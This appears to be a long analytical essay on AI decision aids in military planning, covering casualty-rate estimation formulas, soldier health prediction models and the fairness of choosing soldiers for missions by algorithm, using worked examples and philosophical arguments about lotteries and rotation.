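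In May 2026, the Air Force linked tools for three of these functions in an experiment called MASH. One program identified what crews could do about a target, another matched weapons to it, and a third added the support those weapons would need. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time. The team's week of practice may account for some of the improvement. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that the data were still being analyzed and that the early trends resembled those of previous rounds. Linking tools makes their errors matter more. If each of three programs is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 73% of the time.

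### The Chinese landing exercise

China's National University of Defense Technology compared its own AI system with five experienced officers in a simulated beach landing. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the system made decisions 43% faster than the officers and identified relevant information with more than 90% accuracy. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber adds that the officers averaged 12 years' experience and that the system's accuracy held under simulated heavy jamming.

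DonanımHaber describes a system that identifies the unknown facts a mission depends on and alerts the commander to them. At one point it recommended sending scouts to check for a possible ambush. That would be valuable to the battalion outside the village, where the position of one machine gun could decide the night plan, but it differs from ranking plans. Despite the headline, the exercise doesn't show that software commanded a landing better than people.

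The accuracy figure is also incomplete. DonanımHaber calls it recall, which normally means the share of important items that a system finds. A system that flagged every report as important would have perfect recall and be useless, so a commander would also need to know how many of its alerts were false. Neither report gives that number, names an outside assessor or mentions any check in a real operation. The university's team built the system and set up the contest, and five officers are too few to represent a profession. According to DonanımHaber, the researchers acknowledge that they trained the system only for landings and that it depends on records of a commander's past decisions, so it has little information about a new commander.

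### When the enemy can predict the plan

A program that always chooses the highest-scoring plan will choose the same one whenever it has the same inputs. Schubert and colleagues use unit values and loss tables that anyone can read, so an enemy who knew that a battalion relied on their method could run the same search and wait at the recommended place. Even without the software, the enemy might be able to predict the battalion's plans by watching how it behaved in several attacks. If a whole army bought one planning tool, its battalions would give the enemy many more examples to learn from.

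A new set of invented numbers for the village illustrates the drawback of this. The attackers can come through the woods or along the road, and the defenders can cover one route or the other with their machine guns.

| Attackers' route | Chance of success if defenders guard the road | Chance of success if defenders guard the woods |
|---|---|---|
| Woods | 80% | 30% |
| Road | 50% | 70% |

The intelligence officer thinks the defenders will guard the road, so the tool ranks an attack through the woods first, with an 80% chance of success. If the defenders can predict this ranking, they will guard the woods, and the chance falls to 30%. Always attacking by the road would guarantee at least a 50% chance. The attackers can do better by choosing at random, taking the woods two times in seven and the road five times in seven. Their chance of success is then about 59% whichever route the defenders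 guard, so studying the software doesn't help the defenders.

Human staffs also have habits, and an enemy can study a doctrinal manual as easily as a loss table. A tool could make an army less predictable if it offered several good but different plans, as the Swedish grouping method does, and if those plans came from a simulation in which the enemy responds. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the latest DASH round looked at game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent does, but gives no speed or error figures.

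Randomness is harder to accept in a real battalion than on paper, because two times in seven the commander would send soldiers through the woods on a random draw, and some of them might die there. A commander who is fairly sure that the defenders haven't studied the battalion's methods may reasonably prefer the plan with the 80% forecast. The commander has to judge separately what the enemy knows, because the tool's ranking already rests on an assumption about it.

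## Estimating casualties, from the whole force to one soldier

Every plan the battalion compares comes with an estimate of losses, which medical planners need as well as the commander. Surgeons, blood and ambulances have to be in place before the attack starts, so the planners must estimate how many soldiers will need them. A similar calculation can be made for a single soldier, but the result mostly reflects where that soldier will be and what job he or she will do there.

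### The medical planners' formula

American medical planners use the Casualty Rate Estimation Tool, part of a software package called the Medical Planners' Toolkit. *Forecasting Wounded-In-Action Casualty Rates for Ground Combat Operations*, by D'Souza, Zouris and colleagues, explains how the tool works and proposes a replacement for its central calculation. When they wrote the paper, the tool was the only one the US Department of Defense had accredited for estimating injuries and illnesses in operational plans. The proposed calculation covers only soldiers wounded in action, so a commander who wants total losses has to add the dead, the captured and the missing.

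The tool works with a rate, the number of wounded per 1,000 soldiers per day. In the older version, the planner chose a level of fighting, from "peace operations" to "intense", and the tool looked up a baseline rate for it. It then multiplied the baseline by factors for region, terrain, climate, force size and how close the troops were to the fighting. All the baselines rested on a total of seven data points. The "heavy" rate came from the second battle of Fallujah in 2004. The "intense" rate came from the battle of Hue, a city in Vietnam, and the tool used it as the baseline even for an intense tank battle in open country.

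D'Souza and colleagues replaced the baselines with a formula fitted to 291 operations, from the Second World War to Afghanistan, and planned to put it into the next versions of the toolkit. They tried seven methods, including neural networks and random forests. The most accurate was ridge regression, which fits a weight to each variable but pulls the weights towards zero, so that the formula doesn't follow the accidents of a small dataset too closely. Its main part is short enough to work out on a calculator:

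ln(rate) = 4.0986 − 0.1577 × ln(soldiers) − 0.4630 × ln(days) + adjustments

The adjustments are all zero for an attack on a built-up area in a temperate climate against a "near peer", meaning an army about as capable as one's own. Rugged ground lowers the rate by about a third, and an insurgent enemy by about half. Because of the weight on days, a ten-day operation has about a third of the daily rate of a one-day operation, presumably because long operations include quiet days.

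For the village, the calculation starts with a small fudge. The formula's data include no force of fewer than 800 soldiers, so the tool treats the battalion's 600 as 800. For one day of fighting, the rate comes to 21.0 wounded per 1,000. The planner then says what kind of action it is. An attack against heavy resistance multiplies the rate by 2.278, giving 47.8. Suppose that 400 soldiers are in the close fighting and 200 are just behind it, in what the tool calls the forward support area, where the rate is 18.8% of the rate at the front. The expected number is then

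400 × 0.0478 + 200 × 0.0478 × 0.188 ≈ 19.1 + 1.8 ≈ 21 wounded

If the planner expects light resistance instead, the multiplier is 0.942 and the estimate is about 9. Another setting records which side has the advantage, and it lowers the estimate of 21 to about 15 if the planner chooses the American side or raises it to about 34 if the planner chooses the enemy. The estimate for the same battalion on the same ground could be as low as 6 or as high as 34, depending on two menu choices about the defenders. The planner has to base those choices on the same intelligence report everyone else has, and the multipliers for resistance come from the Korean War alone.

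### How wide the range should be

The tool can turn the expected number into a range by simulating casualties with a Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur when they happen independently at a known average rate. With an average of 21 wounded, about 95% of the simulated attacks would have between 12 and 30.

That range is much too narrow for the village, because one shell can wound six people, so wounds aren't independent, and because nobody knows the true rate. D'Souza and colleagues' own test gives an idea of how wrong the estimated rate can be. They held back 87 of the operations and compared forecasts with results on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. The new formula's typical error was 0.82 (a factor of 2.3), compared with 1.11 (a factor of 3.0) for the existing tool and 1.19 for Trevor Dupuy's method. If errors the size of the new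 formula's apply to the village and follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the 95% range runs from about 4 wounded to more than 100.

The improvement on those 87 operations is real, but some of it may be due to the researchers splitting the data at random. This meant the formula was fitted to other operations in the same wars, while the older methods were not refitted to them. A war absent from the formula's data would be a harder test. Its near-peer cases end with Korea in 1953, as D'Souza and colleagues point out, and weapons, body armour and medical evacuation have changed since then.

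The word "expected" is also a technical problem, because a formula that predicts a logarithm gives roughly the middle result when converted back, with half of battles worse and half better. The average is higher because a few very bloody battles pull it up. With errors of 0.82, it would be about 40% higher, or 29 wounded for the village instead of 21. D'Souza and colleagues call their result a mean, but their equations don't correct for this difference.

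Larger totals are easier to forecast, provided the errors are independent. If 25 battalions each fought such a battle, some forecasts would be too high and others too low, and the typical error in the total would be around a fifth of that total. For a single battle, the typical error is nearly as large as the average. But errors that affect every battle don't cancel out. If drones have made all roads deadlier than they were in Korea, all 25 forecasts will be too low. The forecasts for the 1991 Gulf War covered a whole army and were still many times too high.

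### Beds, blood and helicopters

A medical planner estimates supplies by multiplying the number of wounded by the average amount each will need. If a quarter of the wounded need eight units of blood each, a battalion with 21 wounded would need about 42 units. But 21 is the middle forecast, so 42 units would be too few in about half of such attacks. To have enough in four attacks out of five, the planner would need to prepare for about 42 wounded and send 84 units.

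Deciding how much margin to add takes judgement, because a shortage of blood can kill someone who would have lived, while an excess takes up transport that combat units need, as Anderson argues happened in the Gulf War.

Evacuation also depends on where and when soldiers are wounded. *Artificial Intelligence for Medical Evacuation in Great-Power Conflict* (Jenkins, Lunday and Robbins, 2020) proposed predicting demand in each area from mission plans, expected enemy positions and past casualties. A second program would then decide where to station helicopters and ambulances. The US military's rule was to send the closest available unit. If only one helicopter is left, sending it for a broken ankle may leave none for a soldier with a severed artery ten minutes later. Jenkins and colleagues cite a simulated campaign in Syria in which a program that accounted for possible later calls did over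 30% better than the closest-unit rule on a lifesaving measure based on response time.

This proposal was tested on an invented scenario, but it's a sensible use of an uncertain forecast. If staff station a helicopter in the wrong valley because of the forecast, they can often move it. But if a program holds the helicopter back for a predicted patient, a real patient has to wait. Jenkins and colleagues want a human to make that decision.

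### Where soldiers are and who they are

An average of 21 wounded among 600 soldiers is an average risk of 3.5%, but hardly anyone in the battalion faces exactly that. In the calculation above, a soldier in the close fighting has a 4.8% chance of being wounded, and one in the forward support area has a 0.9% chance. This difference comes entirely from exposure, meaning where a soldier is, what they are doing and for how long. The formula doesn't include personal traits such as age, fitness, experience and tiredness.

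How much location matters depends on the war. D'Souza and colleagues worked out ratios from casualties in Korea, Iraq and Afghanistan:

| Location | Near-peer enemy (Korea) | Failed-state enemy (Iraq) | Insurgents (Afghanistan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close fighting | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forward support area | 19% | 26% | 46% |
| Rear support area | 7% | 14% | 31% |

Soldiers in the rear had a casualty rate that was 7% of the front-line rate in Korea and 31% in Afghanistan. A program trained on data from Korea would have badly underestimated their relative risk in Afghanistan.

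The best evidence on exposure and experience together comes from British bomber crews in the Second World War, because their headquarters counted every aircraft that took off and every one that failed to return. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who joined the statisticians at Bomber Command, described their work in *A Failure of Intelligence* (Dyson, 2006). When 444 bombers attacked Berlin in November 1943, only 9 were lost, because a second force flying to Mannheim drew most of the German fighters away. The following March, the Germans shot down 94 of 795 bombers sent to Nuremberg. The loss rate was 2% on the first raid and almost 12% on the second, and nobody could have predicted that difference from information about the individual airmen.

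In *Against All Odds*, Hudson studied squadron records for 1,623 flights, 129 of which ended in a loss. Flying in daylight raised the chance of being shot down by about 16 percentage points, from roughly 8%. Each extra 1,000 feet of altitude lowered it by about 0.8 points, and cloud also lowered it. Hudson found the older Wellington about 6 points safer than the Lancaster that replaced it. That difference may reflect when and where each aircraft flew more than the aircraft itself, since the model has no variable for the year. The flights came from only three squadrons, and Hudson did not test the effect of crew experience.

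Risk also accumulates over time, so a 5% risk per flight is easy to underestimate when a crew flies every few nights. If the risk stays the same, a crew's chance of surviving 30 flights is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21%. Dyson puts the real figure for a 30-flight tour at about 25%.

### Did experience keep bomber crews alive?

Bomber Command told its crews that their chances would improve after the first few flights, and the crews believed it. Comparing the loss rates of novices and veterans is not enough to check this, because the two groups may fly on different raids. Suppose that one raid loses 2% of its aircraft and another loses 10%, and experience makes no difference on either. If 80 out of 100 veteran crews fly on the easy raid and 80 out of 100 novice crews fly on the hard one, the veterans lose 3.6% and the novices 8.4%. Experience then seems to more than halve the danger,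 although the whole difference comes from which raids the crews were sent on.

Dyson dealt with this by comparing crews only within the same raid and the same type of aircraft. For each group, he worked out how many losses to expect among experienced crews if experience made no difference, and subtracted that from their actual losses. He then added up the differences across all the raids and found no benefit from experience.

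The result is surprising even if flying taught the crews nothing, because the less skilful and careful crews should have been shot down earlier, leaving better crews among the veterans. Dyson's explanation is that most losses came from German fighters that flew underneath the bombers in the dark, where no crew could see them, and fired upwards with guns set at a steep angle. His section didn't know about these guns until it was too late to counter them, and he blamed himself for not asking what could be killing novices and veterans equally.

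Dyson gave no numbers for this result, so nobody can tell how large a benefit he could have missed. He was also writing more than 60 years later, and his result applies to only one period of the war. 429sqn.ca's *Opinions from inside the Operational Research Section of Bomber Command* quotes a first-person account, apparently also Dyson's, which says that experienced crews survived better in the early years of the war and that an earlier study had confirmed it. Both findings could be right, because experience helps when crews can learn to avoid the danger, and a new enemy weapon can make that experience useless within months. A program trained on the earlier records would have kept predicting better survival for experienced crews after their advantage had gone.

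The crews' own judgement was mixed. They kept switching off a radar that was supposed to warn them of fighters, and Dyson found that the radar saved nobody. But they gave far too much weight to the risk of collision, because they often saw frightening near-collisions and almost never saw a fighter. They therefore tried to keep away from the other bombers, although a bomber flying alone was an easier target. By Dyson's estimate, collisions destroyed 0.07% of aircraft per flight, compared with total losses of about 5%.

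A soldier's traits can also stand in for exposure to danger. Parry and Easton, in *'Filling the Ranks'*, cite research by David Gee and Anna Goodman in which British recruits who joined at 16 were twice as likely to be killed or injured in Afghanistan as those who enlisted after 18. Age may matter in itself, but if the youngest recruits more often ended up in the infantry, their jobs could explain much of the difference. A program given only their ages would attribute all of it to age. To separate the effects of age and job, researchers would have to compare soldiers of different ages who did the same job in the same place.

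### What tools predict about individual soldiers

Armies do make forecasts about individual soldiers, but these concern health and performance. The US Army's MASTR-E programme collected data on over 200 soldiers during a 72-hour exercise, and Kim, Dougherty and colleagues (2024) used part of the data to forecast fatigue on a march in *Multimodal Machine Learning Framework for Soldier Fatigue Prediction*. In *Predictive Detection of Cognitive Degradation in Operational Environments Using Wearable Sensors*, a poster presented in 2026, Saxon, Boberg and colleagues looked for days when soldiers were mentally slow. *MERIT Delivers on Its Name with AI to Improve Military Medical Readiness*, from the research organisation MITRE, covers illness over months and describes a program that warns doctors when a condition may end a soldier's career. *Harnessing Data for Decisions*, from the Army's institute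 for environmental medicine (USARIEM), describes early work on training injuries.

| Source | People studied | What the tool predicts | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 33 marchers, chosen from 113 | A jump in heart-rate workload 30 minutes ahead | AUC 0.78, with 13% of alarms correct |
| Saxon and colleagues | 93 soldiers over 1,389 person-days | Slow reactions on the same day | AUC 0.65 in one group and 0.58 in another |
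| MITRE | Records of over 3 million soldiers | A health condition that will stop a soldier doing the job within six months | No figure given |
| USARIEM | Over 4,000 trainees | Injuries to muscles, bones and joints | No figure given; exploratory |

Kim and colleagues built and tested their fatigue model on only 33 of the 113 soldiers who finished both marches, those who met the researchers' definition of fatigue at some point. Predicting 30 minutes ahead, the model identified 70% of the fatigued moments and correctly ruled out fatigue in 70% of the others. But because fatigued moments were rare, 87% of its alarms were false. A real unit would also include soldiers like the other 80, for whom every alarm would be false. If the model did equally well on them, only about 4% of its alarms would be right.

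The definition of fatigue is also odd. A soldier counted as fatigued when the heart-rate workload of the last 20 minutes was at least 1.3 times the average since the march began. A hard push up a hill near the end could meet that test, but struggling at a steady, exhausting rate from the start would not. The idea behind the threshold comes from research on professional cricketers, rugby players and Australian footballers, and usually compares a week's training with a month's. The march study did not test whether soldiers labelled as fatigued were injured more often.

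Saxon and colleagues used a more direct measure. Soldiers at the Army's National Training Center in California took a three-minute reaction test, and a day counted as bad if the soldier's time was in the slowest third of their own results. In the unit under training, the model flagged 39% of the bad days and wrongly flagged 20% of the others. About half of its flags were right, compared with a third if it had picked days at random. The researchers call this a screening signal rather than a diagnosis.

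The soldiers averaged 5.2 hours of sleep a night. One bad night didn't predict slower reactions, but lost sleep over three nights was associated with them. On 53% of their bad days, soldiers didn't report feeling sleepier than usual, which is a good reason to measure them. Even so, asking them how sleepy they felt improved the model more than any sensor did. The model detects slowness only on the day it happens, so the battalion couldn't use it to predict who would be slow on a later day.

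MITRE's program, MERIT, forecasts the 24 most common conditions that end military careers, six months ahead. Its interface shows a doctor how the probability changes over time. MITRE says the results were "robust" for every condition it tested, but MITRE built the program, and readers can't check the claim without an error rate.

Post-traumatic stress is the leading cause of disability among American service members, according to MITRE, so MERIT presumably covers it. The program looks for a condition that is getting worse in a soldier's medical history, which is different from predicting before a mission who will be traumatised by it. For suicide, USARIEM says its database, which links more than 25 military record systems, has been used to study trends in deaths and attempts. Those trends describe the Army as a whole, and predicting suicide for a named soldier is very hard because it is so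 rare. At an invented rate of 30 suicides a year among 100,000 soldiers, a tool that identified half the cases in advance and wrongly flagged only 5% of everyone else would flag about 5,000 soldiers, 15 of whom would die by suicide. Offering all 5,000 a conversation with a doctor might be well worth it, but treating them all as dangerous to themselves would do a great deal of harm and might teach other soldiers to hide their symptoms.

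### Why a health score is not a forecast of being hit

None of these tools has any information about the enemy. A wrist sensor can measure how a soldier slept, but whether a mortar shell lands beside that soldier depends on the mortar crew, the soldier's route and the timing. No public account describes a fielded tool that forecasts whether a particular soldier will die in combat. A secret one could exist, but it would have the same shortage of data.

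Health may still affect the risk. A tired driver could miss the disturbed earth over a mine, and an injured soldier could be slow to reach cover. To measure this effect, researchers would have to record soldiers' condition before many battles and compare those who did the same job in the same place. Saxon and colleagues had no data on injuries or mission outcomes. Researchers can't safely assume the answer, because experience seemed bound to help the bomber crews and apparently didn't.

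Such a tool, if built, could easily get a respectable score without detecting any differences between individual soldiers. In the village calculation, a program given only the list of the 400 soldiers in the close fighting would have an AUC of about 0.63, close to the wearable model's 0.65 for slow reactions. Among those 400, its predictions would be no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.5. If the developer then added age, fitness and sleep, the program might pick up traits that happen to be common in rifle companies, and the score would seem to show that those traits predict an individual's risk. A buyer should ask how well the tool separates soldiers with the same exposure.

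### Two hundred soldiers

Suppose somebody builds the tool anyway, and a commander uses it before sending 200 soldiers on a mission. On similar missions, 2% of soldiers have been killed or wounded, so the commander can expect about four casualties. The tool correctly flags half of the soldiers who will become casualties and wrongly flags 20% of the others. These numbers are invented, but a tool that gives only a yes or a no and has these error rates would have an AUC of 0.65.

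| | Killed or wounded | Unhurt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 157 | 159 |
| Total | 4 | 196 | 200 |

The tool flags about 41 soldiers, of whom about 2 become casualties, and it misses 2 other casualties. A flagged soldier has roughly a 5% chance of being killed or wounded, nearly four times the 1.3% chance for the others. But a soldier marked "high risk" still has about a 95% chance of coming back unhurt.

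The low base rate causes most of the false alarms. If 20% of soldiers on the mission became casualties, the same tool would flag 52 people, 20 of whom would be casualties. At 2%, half of those flagged would be casualties only if the tool wrongly flagged about 1% of the unhurt soldiers instead of 20%. None of the health tools with published error rates comes close to that, although they predict far more common events.

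It also matters why the 41 were flagged. If the tool has mostly identified the soldiers who will walk at the front, anyone who replaces them will take on the same risk. The flag would then be a reason to change the route or send a drone ahead, but it would be little help in deciding who should go.

The commander couldn't tell from the mission whether the tool worked, because flagging 41 soldiers at random would still include at least two of the four casualties about one time in five.

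## Choosing soldiers for a mission by algorithm

A commander who had a risk score for every soldier could leave behind those at highest risk and send the rest. No public account describes an army that picks a patrol this way. Armies want software for personnel decisions further from the fighting, such as whom to recruit, which job to give a recruit, whom to offer a bonus to stay and who is medically ready. Picking a patrol by predicted survival would use similar mathematics, but it would also shift danger from some soldiers to others based on scores that are probably inaccurate.

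### Personnel software so far

*Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense* (Cabreros, Snoke and colleagues, 2023), a report for the research organisation RAND, found that the Pentagon was investing heavily in research but did not yet rely on machine learning to manage its people. That finding is three years old and may no longer hold. In Britain, the training case study *Armed Forces Recruitment* describes software that screens applicants by fitness, cognitive ability and psychological resilience. The case study is meant to start discussions among developers and doesn't show that such a system is in service.

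*Legal, Moral, and Ethical Implications of Machine Learning for Personnel Management* (Gelder, Lockwood and colleagues, 2023) contains four fictional cases about what American forces could do with technology that exists or soon will. The team works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon.

In one hypothetical case, a promotion board receives computer-generated scores for each officer, including the chance that a captain will succeed in a major's most important jobs. Pentagon policy has allowed boards to consider automated summaries of an officer's record since 2013, but Gelder and colleagues say that no service used machine learning to produce them. In another, recruiters for the Marine Raiders, a special operations force, approach Marines with at least a 75% predicted chance of completing selection and training. The completion rate rises from 20%, which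 was the real rate for enlisted Marines, to an invented figure of 45%.

In the third case, an Army captain has told only her parents that she plans to leave the Army. She receives an email offering a bonus and a chance to apply for a fully funded master's degree if she stays for five more years. A model had used her career history, family status and other records to predict that she would leave. In the last case, the Air Force Reserve and National Guard forecast how many people will leave each speciality so that they can book enough training places for the replacements.

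The training forecast is the easiest to defend. Gelder and colleagues note that predictions about groups are likely to be sounder than predictions about individuals, and a mistake in this forecast only leaves a classroom seat empty. A battalion could use the same method to estimate how many of its drivers will be fit in three weeks. Choosing which driver goes on Thursday requires a prediction about an individual, and unlike the captain who received the email, the driver can't decline.

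### Selection as an optimisation

To choose soldiers by computer, somebody has to turn the choice into an objective and a set of constraints. Let x be 1 if soldier i goes on mission m and 0 if not, and let r be the soldier's predicted chance of being killed or wounded on one mission. A program that aims for the fewest expected casualties solves this problem:

minimise Σ rᵢ × xᵢₘ over all soldiers and missions, with Σᵢ xᵢₘ = 4 for every mission

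The second part is the constraint that each mission needs four soldiers. Other constraints might require a medic on every team, limit the number of missions per soldier, or keep certain people together. A computer can solve a problem of this size almost instantly.

A different objective gives a different list. To spread the danger evenly, the program would minimise the highest total risk that any one soldier carries:

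minimise the largest value of Σₘ rᵢ × xᵢₘ among the soldiers

To maximise the chance of success, an algorithm would need a forecast for each possible team, which is much harder to get than a forecast for each soldier. Eight soldiers can form 70 different teams of four, and most of those teams will never have worked together.

The objective is a value judgement, like V in the village calculation, so the commander should set it. The constraints come from several sources. A doctor may rule a soldier out, a sergeant may know that two soldiers work badly together, and the brigade may have rules about rest. Developers are most likely to leave cohesion out of the formula, because nobody has a good way to measure it, and the program then gives it no weight. In the Raider story, the Marines consider letting the most promising candidates skip part of the selection course, but worry about losing the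 bonding that happens there.

If the only aim were to have the fewest casualties, the best choice would be to send nobody. The formula prevents this by requiring four soldiers to go, but real armies have come close to it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011) criticises force-protection policies in the Balkans that kept soldiers from missions that might harm them. This put the mission at risk instead, and other policies might have put civilians at risk. McMahan's *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* describes how NATO protected its pilots in the 1999 Kosovo intervention by bombing from beyond the range of Serbian anti-aircraft fire, and lost nobody.

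The law doesn't determine the objective either. A British teaching card on military ethics, *As a commander, should you ever pursue an operation*, notes that a commander may lawfully choose the plan that would lose more soldiers, especially if it spares civilians, but that a lawful choice may still be professionally unacceptable.

### Eight soldiers, ten missions

Suppose that eight soldiers are available for ten missions and that each mission needs four of them. A tool gives four of the soldiers a 2% risk of being killed or wounded on each mission and the other four a 4% risk. If the scores are right, the possible schedules compare like this:

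| Schedule | Missions per 2% soldier | Missions per 4% soldier | Expected casualties | Total risk of each 2% soldier | Total risk of each 4% soldier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always send the 2% soldiers | 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 18% | 0% |
| Fewest casualties, with at most seven missions each | 7 | 3 | 1.04 | 13% | 12% |
| Equal total risk | about 6.7 | about 3.3 | 1.07 | 13% | 13% |
| Equal rotation | 5 | 5 | 1.2 | 10% | 18% |

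Over ten missions, always sending the soldiers with a 2% risk per mission avoids 0.4 casualties compared with rotation, or about four per 100 missions. It also raises each of those soldiers' total risk from about 10% to 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18), while the other four face no risk from these missions.

The expected totals assume that four soldiers from the planned group go on every mission, but a badly wounded soldier would drop out. If nobody replaced the casualties, later missions would be short-handed and the totals would fall slightly, to 0.73 for always sending the 2% soldiers and 1.12 for rotation. If others among the eight replaced them, those soldiers would face more risk than the table shows.

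Constraints can change the result considerably. If a commander limits each soldier to seven missions, perhaps purely for rest, a program that minimises casualties produces almost the same schedule as one that equalises risk. Skill requirements can also reduce the saving. If every team needs a medic and the only two medics are both 4% soldiers, the lowest possible total is 1.0 casualties, which halves the saving.

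These results depend on how accurate the scores are. If the scores are noise and everyone's true risk is 3%, every schedule produces 1.2 expected casualties. Always sending the supposedly safer four then prevents no casualties, and it gives each of them a total risk of about 26%, compared with 14% under rotation. If the scores are half right and the true risks are 2.5% and 3.5%, always sending the safer four reduces expected casualties by 0.2, and each of them carries a 22% risk instead of 12%. The chosen four will certainly go on more missions, but the reduction in casualties depends on a forecast that nobody has shown to work for individual soldiers.

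### The case for fewest casualties

The argument for always sending the soldiers at lower predicted risk is that fewer people get hurt. Philosophers have debated a starker choice, in which a rescuer can save either five people or one. John Taurek's solution was to toss a coin. Frances Kamm, quoted in Walden's *Aid That Leaves Something to Chance*, replied that the rescuer would then treat five against one exactly like one against one, as if the additional people made no difference. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) thinks the coin toss is the only fair procedure, but that the rescuer should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs the unfairness.

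Broome's reasoning suits the case of the eight soldiers because it treats unfairness as a real harm and asks whether the gain is large enough to justify it. The rescuer knows that five people will live, whereas the commander might avoid 0.4 casualties over ten missions, and only if the scores are right. A commander who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the scores are right, and that they are otherwise noise, can expect to avoid 0.1 casualties, which is a weak reason to double the number of missions for four people.

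The argument holds when the difference in risk is large and well supported by evidence. A soldier with a badly sprained ankle might have several times the usual risk and might also endanger the others. Commanders already leave such soldiers out of missions, and few people would call this unfair to the rest.

### Equal shares, rotation and lotteries

Broome's own theory of fairness, which Piller sets out in *Treating Broome Fairly*, concerns claims. A claim is a reason to give someone a good because the giver owes it to them. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so people with equal claims should get equal treatment. The theory doesn't require anyone to receive anything, and under it, treating everybody equally badly is perfectly fair.

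The good to be shared among the soldiers is a night in camp. If all eight have an equal claim to it, the perfectly fair options are to send everyone or no one. Sending all eight on every mission would mean 2.4 expected casualties, twice as many as rotation, and sending no one would mean abandoning the missions. Because both choices are plainly bad, Broome weighs fairness against other goods. He says there is no formula for this, so the commander still has to judge.

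A lottery is the usual compromise. Broome considers it second best because it gives everyone the same chance of getting the good but still leaves some people without it. Saunders, in *The Equality of Lotteries*, adds that a lottery keeps out unjust influences. When soldiers are chosen for a patrol, these might include a sergeant's grudge or a lieutenant's friendships. Piller rejects the idea that a lottery divides the good. After a draw among eight soldiers, four still have to go on the patrol while the others sleep.

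Over ten missions, though, the burden can be divided, and rotation does this better than repeated lotteries. With a fresh draw each time, a soldier would go on five missions on average but would have about a 5% chance of going on eight or more. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, argues that if one person has already had a chance, that is a reason to give the next one to someone else. An easy way to apply this is to draw each team from the soldiers with the fewest missions so far.

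Piller notes that Broome's theory leaves open what people have a claim to, and so what should be shared equally. If soldiers have a claim to an equal number of missions, rotation is fair, even though the 4% soldiers end up with nearly twice the total risk. If a soldier's claim to stay behind grows with the danger, the 4% soldiers should stay behind twice as often as the others, which in this example produces the schedule with equal total risk. That schedule also leads to fewer casualties than rotation, so fairness and saving lives conflict less than they appear to under the two extreme schedules. Unlike rotation, however, this schedule relies on the risk scores. If everyone's true risk is 3%, it gives the supposedly safer soldiers a total risk of about 18% each and the others about 10%.

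Broome also thinks people with weaker claims deserve some chance, through a lottery weighted by the strength of each claim. The philosopher Brad Hooker finds this highly implausible. If one person needs a medicine to save a life and another needs it to save a little finger, Hooker sees nothing unfair in giving it to the first. Piller would prefer a weighted lottery when claims are nearly equal and satisfy the stronger claim when they are far apart. That seems right for a patrol. If one soldier has been on six missions and another on none, the second should go. If they have been on four and three, it is reasonable to hold a draw in which the soldier with three is slightly more likely to be sent.

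### Volunteers

The Reason opinion piece *What's Fair in War?* measures fairness by how much control people keep over their own lives. It defends the all-volunteer force because each person chooses whether to serve. On this view, a soldier who signed up has accepted danger, and the commander may distribute that danger as the mission requires.

However, soldiers who join an army consent to orders and to danger in general. The four 2% soldiers did not agree to take almost twice the risk because a program had given them good scores. Asking for volunteers before each mission would better respect their choice, but it could lead to more deaths. If the 4% soldiers volunteered every time, expected casualties would rise to 1.6, and each of them would have a 34% chance of being killed or wounded. Volunteering in a small unit is also less free than it looks, because a soldier who doesn't volunteer when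 friends do has to live with them afterwards.

Consent also depends on how the army recruited the soldier. Parry and Easton argue that common British recruiting practices wrong citizens by exposing them to too much moral risk, meaning the danger of taking part in serious wrongdoing. They want to judge recruitment partly by how it distributes that risk. Their argument can be extended to the patrol, because four soldiers who go on every mission also do all the shooting and will have to live with any harm to civilians.

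### Penalising competence

The soldiers with a 2% risk may be safer because they trained harder or notice more. If so, a program that always picks them puts them in more danger because of their skill. In one of Piller's examples, two people finish a job early and one of them can go home. If one did much more of the work, sending the other home seems unfair. Sending the better soldiers on every patrol seems unfair in the same way, since they have if anything earned the night off.

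Armies have always relied on their best people, and a skilled soldier may protect the other three as well. Extra leave or pay could partly compensate for the burden. But a soldier who noticed the pattern would still have an incentive to perform slightly worse, since that could reduce the danger. Alternating the soldiers also gives the weaker ones practice, which might lower their risk. The formula leaves out this effect of practice because it treats each score as fixed for all ten missions.

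This objection applies only if soldiers' scores differ because of skill. They may instead differ mainly because of exposure to danger, such as driving the lead vehicle.

### Named and statistical victims

People often care more about a person they can name than about a statistic. With rotation, there is about a 70% chance of at least one casualty over the ten missions, and any of the eight soldiers could be hit. If the commander always sends the safer four, the chance falls to about 55%, but everyone knows in advance which four might be hit. A parent of one of them could later ask why their child went on all ten missions, while nobody could identify the person whom the schedule saved.

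This helps explain why the policy feels harsh, but it isn't a strong argument against it. The soldiers who stay behind are identifiable people too, and rotation would expose each of them to an 18% risk. The better argument is that the policy puts all the risk on four soldiers. The figure of 0.8 expected casualties doesn't show this, because it adds up the risks of different people. Lazenby cites Alex Voorhoeve and Marc Fleurbaey, who hold that a theory of fairness must consider how chances are distributed if it is to respect the fact that people lead separate lives.

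### Data shaped by earlier choices

Missions provide data only on the soldiers who go. If the commander always sends the soldiers scored at 2%, the ten missions produce 40 results for them and none for those scored at 4%, so nobody can check whether the 4% scores were right. Even if everyone's true risk is 3%, there is about a 30% chance that all ten missions pass without a casualty, and the commander may then credit the tool.

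Rotation would at least produce data on everyone, but slowly. An analyst would need about 1,100 results for each group to have a good chance of distinguishing a 2% risk from a 4% risk. At 20 results per group every ten missions, collecting them would take around 570 missions. By then the enemy would have changed its methods, and most of the eight soldiers would have left.

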